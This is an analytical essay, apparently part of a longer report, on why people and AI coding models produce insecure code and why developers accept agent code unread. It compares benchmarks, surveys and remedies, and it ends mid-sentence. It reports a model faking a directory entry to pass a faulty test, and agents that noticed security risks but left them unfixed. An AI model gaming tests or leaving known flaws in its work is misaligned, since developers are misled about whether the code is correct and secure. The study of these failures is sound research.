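Suppose that Ana, who knows how to hash passwords but forgot to, has unlimited time to finish the registration form. She isn't tired, but nothing in the task or its setting reminds her of security. She uses the time to improve the email check, test the form in six browsers and rewrite the error messages, and the passwords stay unhashed. A model given the same request and unlimited tokens does much the same.

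In the earlier model of cues and knowledge, having no cue means that *c*, the chance of deliberating about security, is zero. That leaves only *p*, the chance that the first answer is already secure, and more time doesn't change it. Unlimited time makes a security check free, but Ana still has to think of doing one. (She might eventually think of it by chance, and so might the model, in which case *c* is a little above zero for both.)

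A model's lack of a deadline doesn't by itself invalidate the analogy. The students who spent up to six and a half hours on a registration form and scored 0 are a real, if imperfect, example of Ana's case, and Kimi-K3's import service is an example of the model's. Premise 4 is still false as stated, because it attributes the model's output to pressures the model doesn't face. It holds if narrowed to say that both a person and a model may write code that works but is insecure when they have no reason to consider security.

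Ana and a model differ in what determines *p* and *c*. Ana's first answer depends on what she has practised, and whether she stops to think may depend on her pay, her sense of responsibility and whether she can picture the people whose passwords she is storing. A model's first answer depends on its training data and rewards. Whether it considers security depends on the same training and on the text in its context, including any insecure code nearby.

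The remedies differ for the same reason. If an employer made Ana liable for a breach, she might start hashing passwords without further reminders. Nobody can make a model liable, and telling it there will be consequences only adds words to the prompt. But teaching Ana to look for flaws doesn't help Ben, while changing a model's training affects everyone who uses that model afterwards, whether or not they think about security.

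## Why developers accept code they have not checked

An insecure line of code from a model does no harm until a developer keeps it. According to premise 3 of the transfer argument, developers keep such lines for much the same reasons they once wrote them themselves: nothing draws their attention to security, and the harm from a flaw is rare, delayed or suffered by someone else.

### How much code goes unread

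*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. These answers are self-reported, so the true amount of careful review is probably lower.

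Some people can't realistically review the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a working healthcare platform. She couldn't have written the code herself, so reading all of it wasn't practical.

Agents also ask for permission to take actions such as running a command or opening a file containing passwords. In the survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to do this than the others (61% against 67%). Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk command this way can be reasonable.

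Records from real use are consistent with the survey. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader might approve just as many. So the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

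Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Approving a command differs from accepting code, since a developer who approves a command without checking it may still read the finished file.

Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each of an agent's steps to watching the work and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

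### Four ways to let a flaw through

Psychologists have described several effects that could lead a developer to keep a line like `save_user(name, email, password)`. These are different mistakes, though people often call them all "overtrust".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A developer shows this bias by accepting a line of code from an assistant that they would question from a new colleague. The bias can produce errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, such as using MD5 because an assistant recommends it. It can also produce errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as missing plain-text storage that the assistant never mentioned.

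Complacency is a drop in how closely people monitor a machine that seems to be working. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to do several flight-simulation tasks while watching an automated system that sometimes failed. People whose system failed at a steady rate caught far fewer of the failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. People did well when watching the system was their only task. A complacent developer might spot the plain-text passwords immediately if they read the file, but they don't read it because they are busy with something else.

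The default effect is the tendency to stay with the option that applies if one does nothing. For example, many more employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically. Coding tools have different defaults. A developer rejects an autocomplete suggestion by continuing to type, but an agent writes its code straight into the project's files, where it stays if the developer does nothing.

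The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Unlike complacent developers, these people were actively looking for targets. The effect also doesn't depend on automation, so it should appear when developers review a very careful colleague's code, where flaws are rare.

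The four effects lead to different expectations about what happens as models get better.

| Effect | What goes wrong | As models improve | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The developer gives the machine's answer too much weight | Developers keep accepting flawed code, perhaps more readily as the model's reputation grows | The same code gets more checking with a colleague's name on it |
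| Complacency | The developer looks less often | Checking declines as trouble-free months add up | Checking recovers after a visible failure, or when the developer has nothing else to do |
| Default effect | The developer leaves things as they are | No change | Acceptance falls if the tool discards code that nobody confirms |
| Low-prevalence effect | The developer looks and doesn't see | A larger share of the remaining flaws gets through | Reviewers of careful human code miss flaws too |

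Better models are unlikely to make any single program less secure, even if complacency and the low-prevalence effect make reviewers worse. In the notation of the first section, the chance that a model writes insecure code and the developer keeps it is *g* × *a*, and *a* can't rise above 1. If *g* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.7, that chance is 28%. If a better model brings *g* down to 0.1 and careless review pushes *a* up to 0.95, the chance falls to 9.5%. With *a* starting at 0.7, any fall in *g* of more than 30% leaves less insecure code, however careless reviewers become. The total amount of insecure code could still grow if developers ship much more code, and the remaining flaws may be the hardest to see.

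The decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, fits complacency and the low-prevalence effect, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, but it also fits boredom. The company doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may just have been those who clicked fastest.

The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work. This is hard to reconcile with a strong automation bias, because people who generally deferred to the machine would also defer to its plans.

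### Two early experiments that seem to disagree

Much of the debate about careless acceptance goes back to *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023). They gave 47 people, mostly university students, five short security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant built on one of OpenAI's early code models, and the other 14 worked without it. The table shows how many wrote secure code, including some whose code didn't fully work.

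| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

The group without the assistant was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .056). When they analysed each task separately in the same way, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" is therefore a little too strong.

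On every task, people with the assistant also rated their code as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, although the 2.0 average may come from just two people.

People who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the task about opening files, people with insecure code rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure code. This looks like automation bias, but people who knew more about file paths may have both written better code and trusted the assistant less because they saw what was wrong with its suggestions. People with security experience also copied less from the assistant. On the database task, they copied 7% of its answers into their code, compared with 25% for people without that experience.

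Developers can accept insecure code without being careless, as one participant's session shows. The assistant supplied code for signing a message but left out a line that loads the necessary library. The participant used the error messages to work out what was missing, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. These checks were quite thorough, but they covered only whether the code worked.

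Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 58 students two weeks to write the functions behind a shopping list in C, and half of the students had autocomplete from another early OpenAI model. They tested whether the assistant increased severe security bugs per line by more than 10%. They could rule this out for code that compiled (*p* = .04), but not quite for code that also passed its tests (*p* = .06). The choice of measure matters a little, because students with the assistant had slightly more severe bugs per function than the others (2.21 against 2.09 in functions that compiled).

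The researchers also found that students who had the assistant wrote about 60% of their code themselves, and that this code contained 63% of the bugs. The suggestions they accepted were therefore about as buggy as their own work. Accepting code unread makes a program less secure only if the developer would have written something better, and these students mostly would not have.

The students didn't accept every suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions that contained the same memory error and accepted five. To reject a suggestion in this tool, the student only had to keep typing.

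The results of the two experiments differ less than their conclusions, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C. They found harm mainly in tasks like encryption, where the assistant's code often used an unsafe library or method and people without the assistant were more likely to look things up.

In a larger and more recent experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelancers to build part of a website, including registration and login. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. The three groups' security scores didn't differ significantly, although the sample was only large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. More experienced programmers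 wrote more secure code.

Such comparisons are a poor test of premise 3, because finished code depends both on what the assistant writes and on what people do with it. A group with AI could do as well as a group without it either because its members checked carefully, or because the AI's code was decent and they checked nothing. To measure acceptance, researchers have to control what the assistant suggests.

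### An assistant rigged to be wrong

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, the freelancers used an imitation of ChatGPT that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated fast hash. The researchers also tested security prompts, warnings about the AI's insecure suggestions, and official guidelines on password storage.

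Of the freelancers who learned that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion. They wrongly thought the suggestion was secure, and often said they were confident that it was.

Automation bias is the obvious candidate to explain this. The freelancers had a suggestion from the assistant and a warning about it, and about a third followed the suggestion. A missing cue can't explain their choice, because a warning about the suggestion on the screen is about as strong a cue as a developer will ever get. The low-prevalence effect can't explain it either, since nobody had to search for the flaw.

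But a knowledge gap would have the same result. Some of the freelancers who worked on the photo-sharing site in 2019 chose MD5 with no AI to suggest it. Someone who already believes that MD5 is safe will accept it from anybody, and may take the warning for a false alarm. To find out whether it matters that the suggestion comes from an AI, researchers could show two groups the same suggestion and warning, but tell one group that the code came from an experienced colleague. If about a third of that group also accepts MD5, the problem is what developers believe about MD5, and trust in AI has little to do with it.

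### Calling a choice biased

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, each spend an hour on their own projects. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading code, running it or asking an AI a question, and labelled 983 of them (48.8%) as biased.

The abstract describes their other headline figure, 56.4%, as the share of biased actions that involved an AI. The counts in the paper show that it is the share of AI-related actions that were biased (456 of 808), which is also how the introduction uses it. The share of biased actions that involved an AI is 46% (456 of 983).

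The researchers labelled 527 of the 1,205 actions without AI as biased, or 44%. They therefore saw bias more often when developers used AI, but they saw a lot of it either way. Using an older list of ten kinds of bias, they labelled 47% of actions as biased, close to the 46% an earlier team had found among developers working without AI.

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Calling a choice biased normally means it departs systematically from a correct one. The bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer, but there is no set answer against which to judge a developer's choices on a private project.

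One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues was building a dashboard and didn't want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages. He asked ChatGPT for a version entirely in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until something ran, which took seven minutes. The researchers count this as a preference for the machine's suggestions, the category in which they include automation bias. But running a dashboard may well be a quicker and more reliable way to find out whether it works than reading the code. Not reading the code would be a mistake only if the dashboard had to be secure or if he needed to understand it later. The researchers also count some harmless behaviour as bias, such as saying "thank you" to a chatbot.

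The researchers assigned the labels by discussing cases until they agreed. This makes the labels consistent within the team, but doesn't show that another team would choose the same ones.

The study had one independent measure of bad choices: whether the developer later undid the action. Developers undid 29.8% of the AI-related actions labelled as biased, and the study's counts imply about 29% for the other AI-related actions. The label therefore made almost no difference overall, although two of the 15 categories did show a link. The measure wouldn't help with security anyway, because developers seldom undo code that seems to work.

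Zhou and colleagues found the category that includes automation bias in 102 of the 808 AI-related actions and in ten of the 14 developers. They never saw the category that includes the default effect, but this is weak evidence against the effect, because an observer can easily overlook someone doing nothing.

An observer can identify a bias without knowing the correct choice if the same person treats identical cases differently. A developer might read a function line by line when it has a colleague's name on it but skim it when it has an AI's name on it, even though the colleague and the AI have the same record of mistakes. The developer can't be right both times, however much checking the function needs. Researchers almost never see such a pair of cases when they watch people work on their own projects, so they have to create one.

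### When a review costs more than it saves

Developers may also skip reviews because reviews aren't worth their time. Let *q* be the chance that the code has a security flaw, *s* the chance that a review finds it, *L* the loss the reviewer can expect from a flaw that gets through, and *C* the cost of the review. Reviewing the code pays if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.2, *s* is 0.3 and a missed flaw would cost the reviewer $500 in extra work and embarrassment. The review then gains the reviewer 0.2 × 0.3 × $500 = $30 on average. If it takes half an hour and the reviewer's time is worth $80 an hour, it costs $40, so the reviewer is better off skipping it. But if the same flaw would cost the firm $10,000, the review is worth $600 to the firm, 15 times its cost. The same mismatch arises when a site's users bear most of the damage from a breach.

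The same rule can explain why developers run code they don't read. Trying out the registration form takes a minute, which costs about $1.30 of the developer's time. If there is a 20% chance that the form doesn't work, a trial would reveal this nine times out of ten, and finding out later would cost $50, the trial saves an average of $9. It is well worth doing, but it doesn't show how the form stores passwords.

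It also fits the difference between plans and commands in Anthropic's data. A plan is short, users can easily tell whether it is what they wanted, and a bad one wastes their own time. A command is usually harmless and often hard to read. For the woman who built the healthcare platform, *s* was close to zero, so reading the code would have been pointless no matter how much harm a flaw might do.

The calculation, like complacency, predicts less checking as models improve. If *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the review is worth $7.50 to the reviewer and $150 to the firm. Once *q* is below about 0.013, even the firm is better off without the review. A decline in checking is therefore not by itself evidence of complacency. If rare flaws are also harder to spot, *s* falls along with *q*, and the review loses its value sooner.

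### Bias or calculation

Some developers in the survey seem to know that they are taking a risk. Those who approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long seem to be making a deliberate trade-off. And 46% of the sample worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

Ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps developers who approve more freely run into more incidents. But if awareness of risk were enough to make people careful, those who knew of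 problems should have been less likely to approve actions this way.

Other answers in the survey are consistent with complacency. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand (*ρ* = .24), as we would expect if competing tasks draw attention away from checking. The calculation would also explain this result, because a review takes more effort when it interrupts other work.

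A purely calculating reviewer would know that the code might be insecure, but the people in these studies weren't knowingly taking a risk to save time. The freelancers who accepted MD5 after a warning thought it was safe. Perry and colleagues' participants thought their insecure code was safer than it was, and the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study seldom doubted the security of their flawed solutions.

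The two explanations can both be true, because someone can calculate sensibly with the wrong numbers. Suppose the reviewer has to pay the firm's entire $10,000 loss, but thinks *q* is 0.01 when it is really 0.2. The review then seems worth $30, so the reviewer still skips it. This error would be easy to make after a long run of AI-written code that caused no visible trouble.

Premise 3 is compatible with either account. The calculation depends on harms that are rare or fall on other people, which is one half of the premise. The participant who tested only whether the code worked illustrates the other half, that nothing draws attention to security. The premise does not include anything specific to machines. Automation bias and the default effect would give developers new reasons to keep insecure code, on top of their old reasons for writing it, but experiments on code do not yet clearly support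 either.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time in a review task with known flaws.

| Change | If developers calculate | If a bias is at work |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own loss from a missed flaw rises from $500 to $10,000 | Many more reviews | Automation bias: little change |
| Identical code comes with an AI's name or a colleague's, and the same stated rate of flaws | No difference | Automation bias: less checking of the AI's code |
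| An announcement that the rate of flaws has risen from 2% to 20% | More reviews at once | Complacency: more reviews only after a visible failure |
| The tool discards code unless the developer clicks to keep it | Almost no difference, since a click costs nothing | Default effect: developers keep less code |
| Reviewers must read every file, but flaws are rare instead of common | The same share of flaws found | Low-prevalence effect: a smaller share found |

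In the first of these experiments, the researchers would have to tell all the reviewers the true rate of flaws. Otherwise, reviewers who badly underestimate it might ignore even the larger loss, and their behaviour would look like automation bias. In the last experiment, the researchers should record how long people spend on each file. Reviewers who read nearly flawless code faster may be saving time on purpose, but if they read just as slowly and still miss a larger share of the flaws, they aren't choosing to miss them.

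Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 is a rough real-world test of the default effect. New sessions on most of its individual and team plans now start without the permission prompts, which users can restore with a keyboard shortcut. People who had good reasons to want the prompts should mostly restore them. If few do, inertia may be the cause, but some users will also have believed the company's claim that the automatic check is safer.

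## Which remedies work, and what that says about the cause

A remedy aimed at the real cause of insecure code should help more than other remedies. For each suspected cause, the table lists the remedy that should help most if the suspicion is right, and a result that would count against it.

| Suspected cause | Remedy it favours | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cue | A reminder about security | Those who know the secure method still don't use it after a reminder |
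| Knowledge gap | Guidance on the specific weakness | A bare reminder works as well as detailed guidance |
| Incentive | Liability for breaches, or a duty to review | Developers who would bear the loss review no more than others |
| Model training | Changed rewards, or tools that check the code | Rewarding security leaves unprompted code as insecure as before |

Changing incentives is the remedy with the least evidence. The freelancers who built the photo-sharing site in 2019, for example, earned the same fee whether or not they stored the passwords securely.

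### One sentence about security

Wu and colleagues reran the Last Secure Code Benchmark with a one-sentence reminder that asked for code that met the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tried a general security prompt on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Anthropic's coding agent. They ran 48 of the short tasks from CWEval, with five sessions per task.

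| Model | Works, without → with reminder | Works and is secure, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (CWEval) | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |

On the harder benchmark, the reminder led three of the four models to write much more secure code, with almost no loss of working programs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had much less room to improve. The insecure share of its working programs fell from about 8% to 1%, but the reminder broke nearly as many programs as it secured.

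Results for older models are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' SecPI experiments, a general security prompt raised QwQ 32B's joint pass rate on CWEval from 48.2% to 54.1%, but lowered the rate for a Qwen model of the same size from 46.9% to 41.8%. The prompt made no difference to QwQ's web applications.

All these prompts explicitly ask for security, so they add a requirement as well as a cue, just as the instruction in the password studies did. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers took 70 vulnerabilities from real applications that people had built with AI agents, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each task three times in each of eight set-ups, 1,680 runs in total. The table shows the six set-ups that used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range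 model.

| Change to a short, non-expert request | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Gives the agent a set of security-hardening instructions | 11.9% |
| Asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Adds detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code, without mentioning security, worked about as well as the hardening instructions. The request resembles the question about unexpected results that helped developers in 2014, and its success is probably the best evidence that something like a cue works on a model. It isn't a pure cue, since production-ready code arguably has to be secure. The researchers also checked only whether the flaw returned, not whether the features worked, so some of the improvement could have come from broken features.

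The detailed instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them more literally. Kimi-K3 made a similar mistake by treating its specification as a complete list of what to do.

A missing cue can't explain every failure. Across all eight set-ups, the flaw came back in 434 runs, and in 90 of those the agent had explicitly recognised the risk. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code.

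### Guidance that breaks the program

If models lack knowledge, detailed guidance should help more than a reminder. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises several studies in which prompts about specific weaknesses worked better than general ones, including one that reports a 94.5% reduction in vulnerabilities. But counting vulnerabilities doesn't measure whether the code still works.

*MACGen* tested several methods on BaxBench, a benchmark of whole web applications. One of them, SecGuide, looks up security guidelines and adds them to the prompt. It reduced the share of GPT-4o's applications that worked from 45.66% to 10.97%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models had the same problem.

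| Model | Plain prompt: works (and is secure) | SecGuide: works (and is secure) | MACGen: works (and is secure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7% (21.2%) | 11.0% (8.2%) | 49.7% (31.1%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% (35.7%) | 18.4% (16.6%) | 62.5% (51.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2% (42.4%) | 28.1% (24.5%) | 79.3% (61.2%) |

The MACGen paper suggests that general guidelines leave the model to work out how each rule applies to its program. SecGuide also led to more basic failures, with the number of GPT-4o's programs that didn't compile rising from 4 to 24 on CWEval's 119 tasks. SecGuide was a rival to the paper's own method, so an independent test would be useful.

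In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Pedro Farinha distinguishes between a model that can't implement a protection and one that doesn't infer that the task requires it. He had Claude models write BaxBench's 28 applications under three conditions. The first prompt didn't mention security, the second included requirements a tool had selected from a security manual, and the third named the weaknesses the tests would check. The table combines his three runs, for a total of 84 attempts per condition.

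| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 73 | 51 | 30% |
| Requirements from the manual | 58 | 49 | 16% |
| Names the tested weaknesses | 67 | 58 | 13% |

The manual's requirements roughly halved the share of insecure applications, but so many applications stopped working that the number that were both secure and working didn't rise. Naming the weaknesses worked better overall, though a developer would have to know them in advance.

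Farinha examined six failures in one run that the plain prompt had avoided. Two were ordinary coding errors. In the other four, the application was stricter than the tests expected. One insisted on passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Another refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied. Some developers would prefer the stricter code, so these failures partly reflect the tests. (The manual is Farinha's own, which gives him a stake in the result.)

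He also tested the requirements on short Python tasks, using a language model to judge the results. Adding them raised the number of log injection tests the code passed from zero to all nine. Log injection is one of the two weaknesses that have hardly improved in any model family. So at least one persistent flaw seems to occur because the model doesn't recognise that the task needs a protection, not because it can't write one.

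### High scores for broken code

Some defences look effective only because researchers measure security without checking that the code works. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three of them on the same Python benchmark. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains it on secure examples, and PromSec keeps revising the prompt until a scanner finds no weaknesses or the process reaches a limit.

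| Defence | CodeQL rates the code secure | Code doesn't run correctly | Passes functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

PromSec had the best scanner score and the most broken code. That is a good reason to distrust scanner scores, but it doesn't prove the defences broke the code, because the comparison didn't include the same models without the defences. The models were also small or old. On a separate set of programming problems, one of SVEN's base models solved only 14.0% on the first try without SVEN and 11.7% with it.

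The exact rates are doubtful too. Tessa and colleagues report a stricter score that requires every scanner and test to agree. SafeCoder scores 10.2%, which is impossible if only 3.0% of its code passed the tests.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that some techniques for generating secure code simply deleted insecure lines or produced "garbage code" unrelated to the task.

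### Planning, testing and repair

Newer methods try to protect function and security together. MACGen divides the work among several AI agents:

1. A planner writes a short plan of what the program must do.
2. A coder writes a draft.
3. A security adviser looks for risks in the task and the draft. If it finds any, it looks up advice in published coding standards and turns it into instructions for this particular program.
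4. The coder writes the program again, following the plan and the instructions.
5. A reviewer checks function and security separately and sends any problems back, for up to two rounds.

Each agent receives only the finished output of the earlier ones. When the researchers also let the agents see each other's full reasoning, the results got worse.

On CWEval, MACGen cut the insecure share of GPT-4o's working code from 37% to 12% with almost no loss of function. On BaxBench, it raised the share of Claude Sonnet 5's applications that both worked and were secure, but roughly four fifths of that gain came from making more applications work. The insecure share of working applications fell only from 27% to 23%. If it had stayed at 27%, the share of applications that both worked and were secure would still have risen from 42% to about 58%.

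Al Mamun and Uddin's method, SecGent, has the model evaluate its own work:

1. A model imagines an insecure version of the program and uses it to search MITRE's catalogue, then picks the five most relevant weaknesses.
2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists.
3. A coding agent writes the program, knowing the weaknesses but not the tests.
4. The system runs the tests and gives the coding agent any error messages, for up to two repairs.
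5. It keeps a repair only if the program passes a test it had failed and still passes any test it had passed.

The first step matters because task descriptions rarely mention the security risk. Searching with the description alone found the relevant weakness among the top five results for 47% of tasks, compared with 89% for the full search.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent raised the joint pass rate on CWEval from 81.2% to 92.1%. Repairs added only 2.7 points of that gain, and the rest came before them. Across the five models tested, repairs made 71 failing programs both functional and secure, and 66 of those hadn't worked at first. So the self-testing mostly fixed functional errors. The information about weaknesses seems to have improved security more, but it provides both a cue and some knowledge, so we can't tell from its success which one the model lacked.

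An incorrect test can also make good code worse. In one case, a test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name. The model's original program was correct, but the model then added a fake entry to the listing to pass the test.

### Rewarding security in training

Training can make a reminder unnecessary. SecPI training improved QwQ 32B's results on CWEval more than the general reminder did, even though the requests to the trained model didn't mention security. But SecPI taught the model by example, so it didn't test the effect of rewards.

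Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group, used both in *SecureVibe*. They trained Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of secure coding, security planning and security testing, then added reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for code that worked and was secure, 0.5 for code that worked but was insecure, and −0.5 for code that failed both sets of tests. The table shows the results on 420 web application tasks held back from training.

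| Stage | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.7% | 18.5% | 45% |
| After the examples | 47.7% | 32.2% | 32% |
| After the rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% | 33% |

The examples brought most of the improvement. The rewards made slightly more applications work but didn't reduce the insecure share, which is not what the reward explanation predicts.

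The way the rewards worked may be the reason. This kind of training compares each attempt with others at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* gets the score

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose that four of eight attempts work but are insecure, and the other four fail both sets of tests. The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each insecure attempt scores (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = +1. Training then encourages insecure code, because none of the attempts was secure. If the other four attempts had been working and secure instead, each insecure one would have scored −1.

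The researchers also tried a method that doesn't depend on the model finding a secure solution by itself. One copy of the model saw hints about the likely flaw, and another learned to imitate its output without seeing the hints. On 78 tasks involving types of weakness absent from the training data, the joint pass rate rose from 7.7% before any training to 19.2%, so the model had learned to write more secure code without the hints.

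### Making people decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think when they would otherwise rely on a quick judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and doctors may have to consider another diagnosis before settling on one. Before showing the assistant's code, a coding tool could ask the developer how passwords should be stored.

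The main evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports an experiment with 199 people. Participants chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came with an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it.

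This result fits the missing-cue account, because the forcing designs gave people a reason to think without giving them more information. But choosing an ingredient is very different from finding a hidden flaw in code. Ana might remember hashing if she had to describe the password storage first, but Ben would write down his mistaken belief about the database password and then accept code that matched it.

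The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least popular. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so a tool like this may do least for developers who are reluctant to think carefully about the code. A developer who accepts 60 pieces of code a day would also spend an hour answering a one-minute question about each.

The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It may fade, since Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen 50 or more permission prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to fill a required box with meaningless text, and that adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline can leave less time to think about the most serious cases. Asking the questions only about code that handles passwords, payments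 or access rights would probably be better.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested a similar step in which AI agents had to choose the most relevant weaknesses from a list and save their choices in a file before changing any code. According to Wang, Peng and colleagues, security hints on that benchmark could make agents focus on security and neglect function.

### Protection that nobody has to remember

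A secure-by-default library protects a program unless someone deliberately turns the protection off. If `save_user` hashed every password it received, the original one-line registration code would be secure whether Ana, Ben or a model wrote it.

CWEval's task about reading data files is a rough natural experiment, because Python had an unsafe loading function and JavaScript had a safe one. Most of the working Python programs were insecure, and none of the JavaScript programs were. The languages differ in other ways, but the gap is very large. Kimi-K3's import service was open to attack for the same reason. The same line of code would have been safe if the default loader in its library, SnakeYAML, had been safe.

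Protection has to be on by default, because making it available isn't enough. In the 2017 password study, a framework with ready-made functions for secure storage didn't help the students who weren't told to store passwords securely. Some security decisions can't be built into a default, though. A library can block access until the developer writes a rule, but the developer still has to decide which patient details a receptionist should see.

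A blocking scanner stops the process when it finds a problem, so it doesn't rely on anyone acting on a warning. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* recommends blocking unresolved risks because agents so often recognised a danger and left it in the code, but it doesn't test this remedy. A block's value depends on what the scanner can find. CodeQL flagged only about a quarter as many samples of Copilot's code as human readers did, so a block based on it would have let most of the flaws through.

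Security tests can catch flaws that a scanner misses, and SecGent shows that an agent can write and run them. But the agent also has to act on the result, which Kimi-K3 sometimes failed to do. A required test should therefore block the code until the code passes or a person has examined the dispute.

### When one reminder helps both

Reminders help both people and models. Far more freelancers hashed the passwords when given a security instruction, and a one-sentence reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate. One possible explanation is that both had overlooked something they knew.

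But a reminder could work for other reasons, so its success doesn't identify the cause. A developer might have forgotten about hashing, or might have thought of it without knowing that the client wanted it. Mentioning security to a model might make its output more like the code that appears alongside discussions of security in its training data.

A simple calculation shows how little the shared remedy proves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a reminder would help both people and models if they have the same underlying problem, and an 80% chance if they have different ones. Starting from even odds, finding that it helps both raises the probability of a shared problem only to

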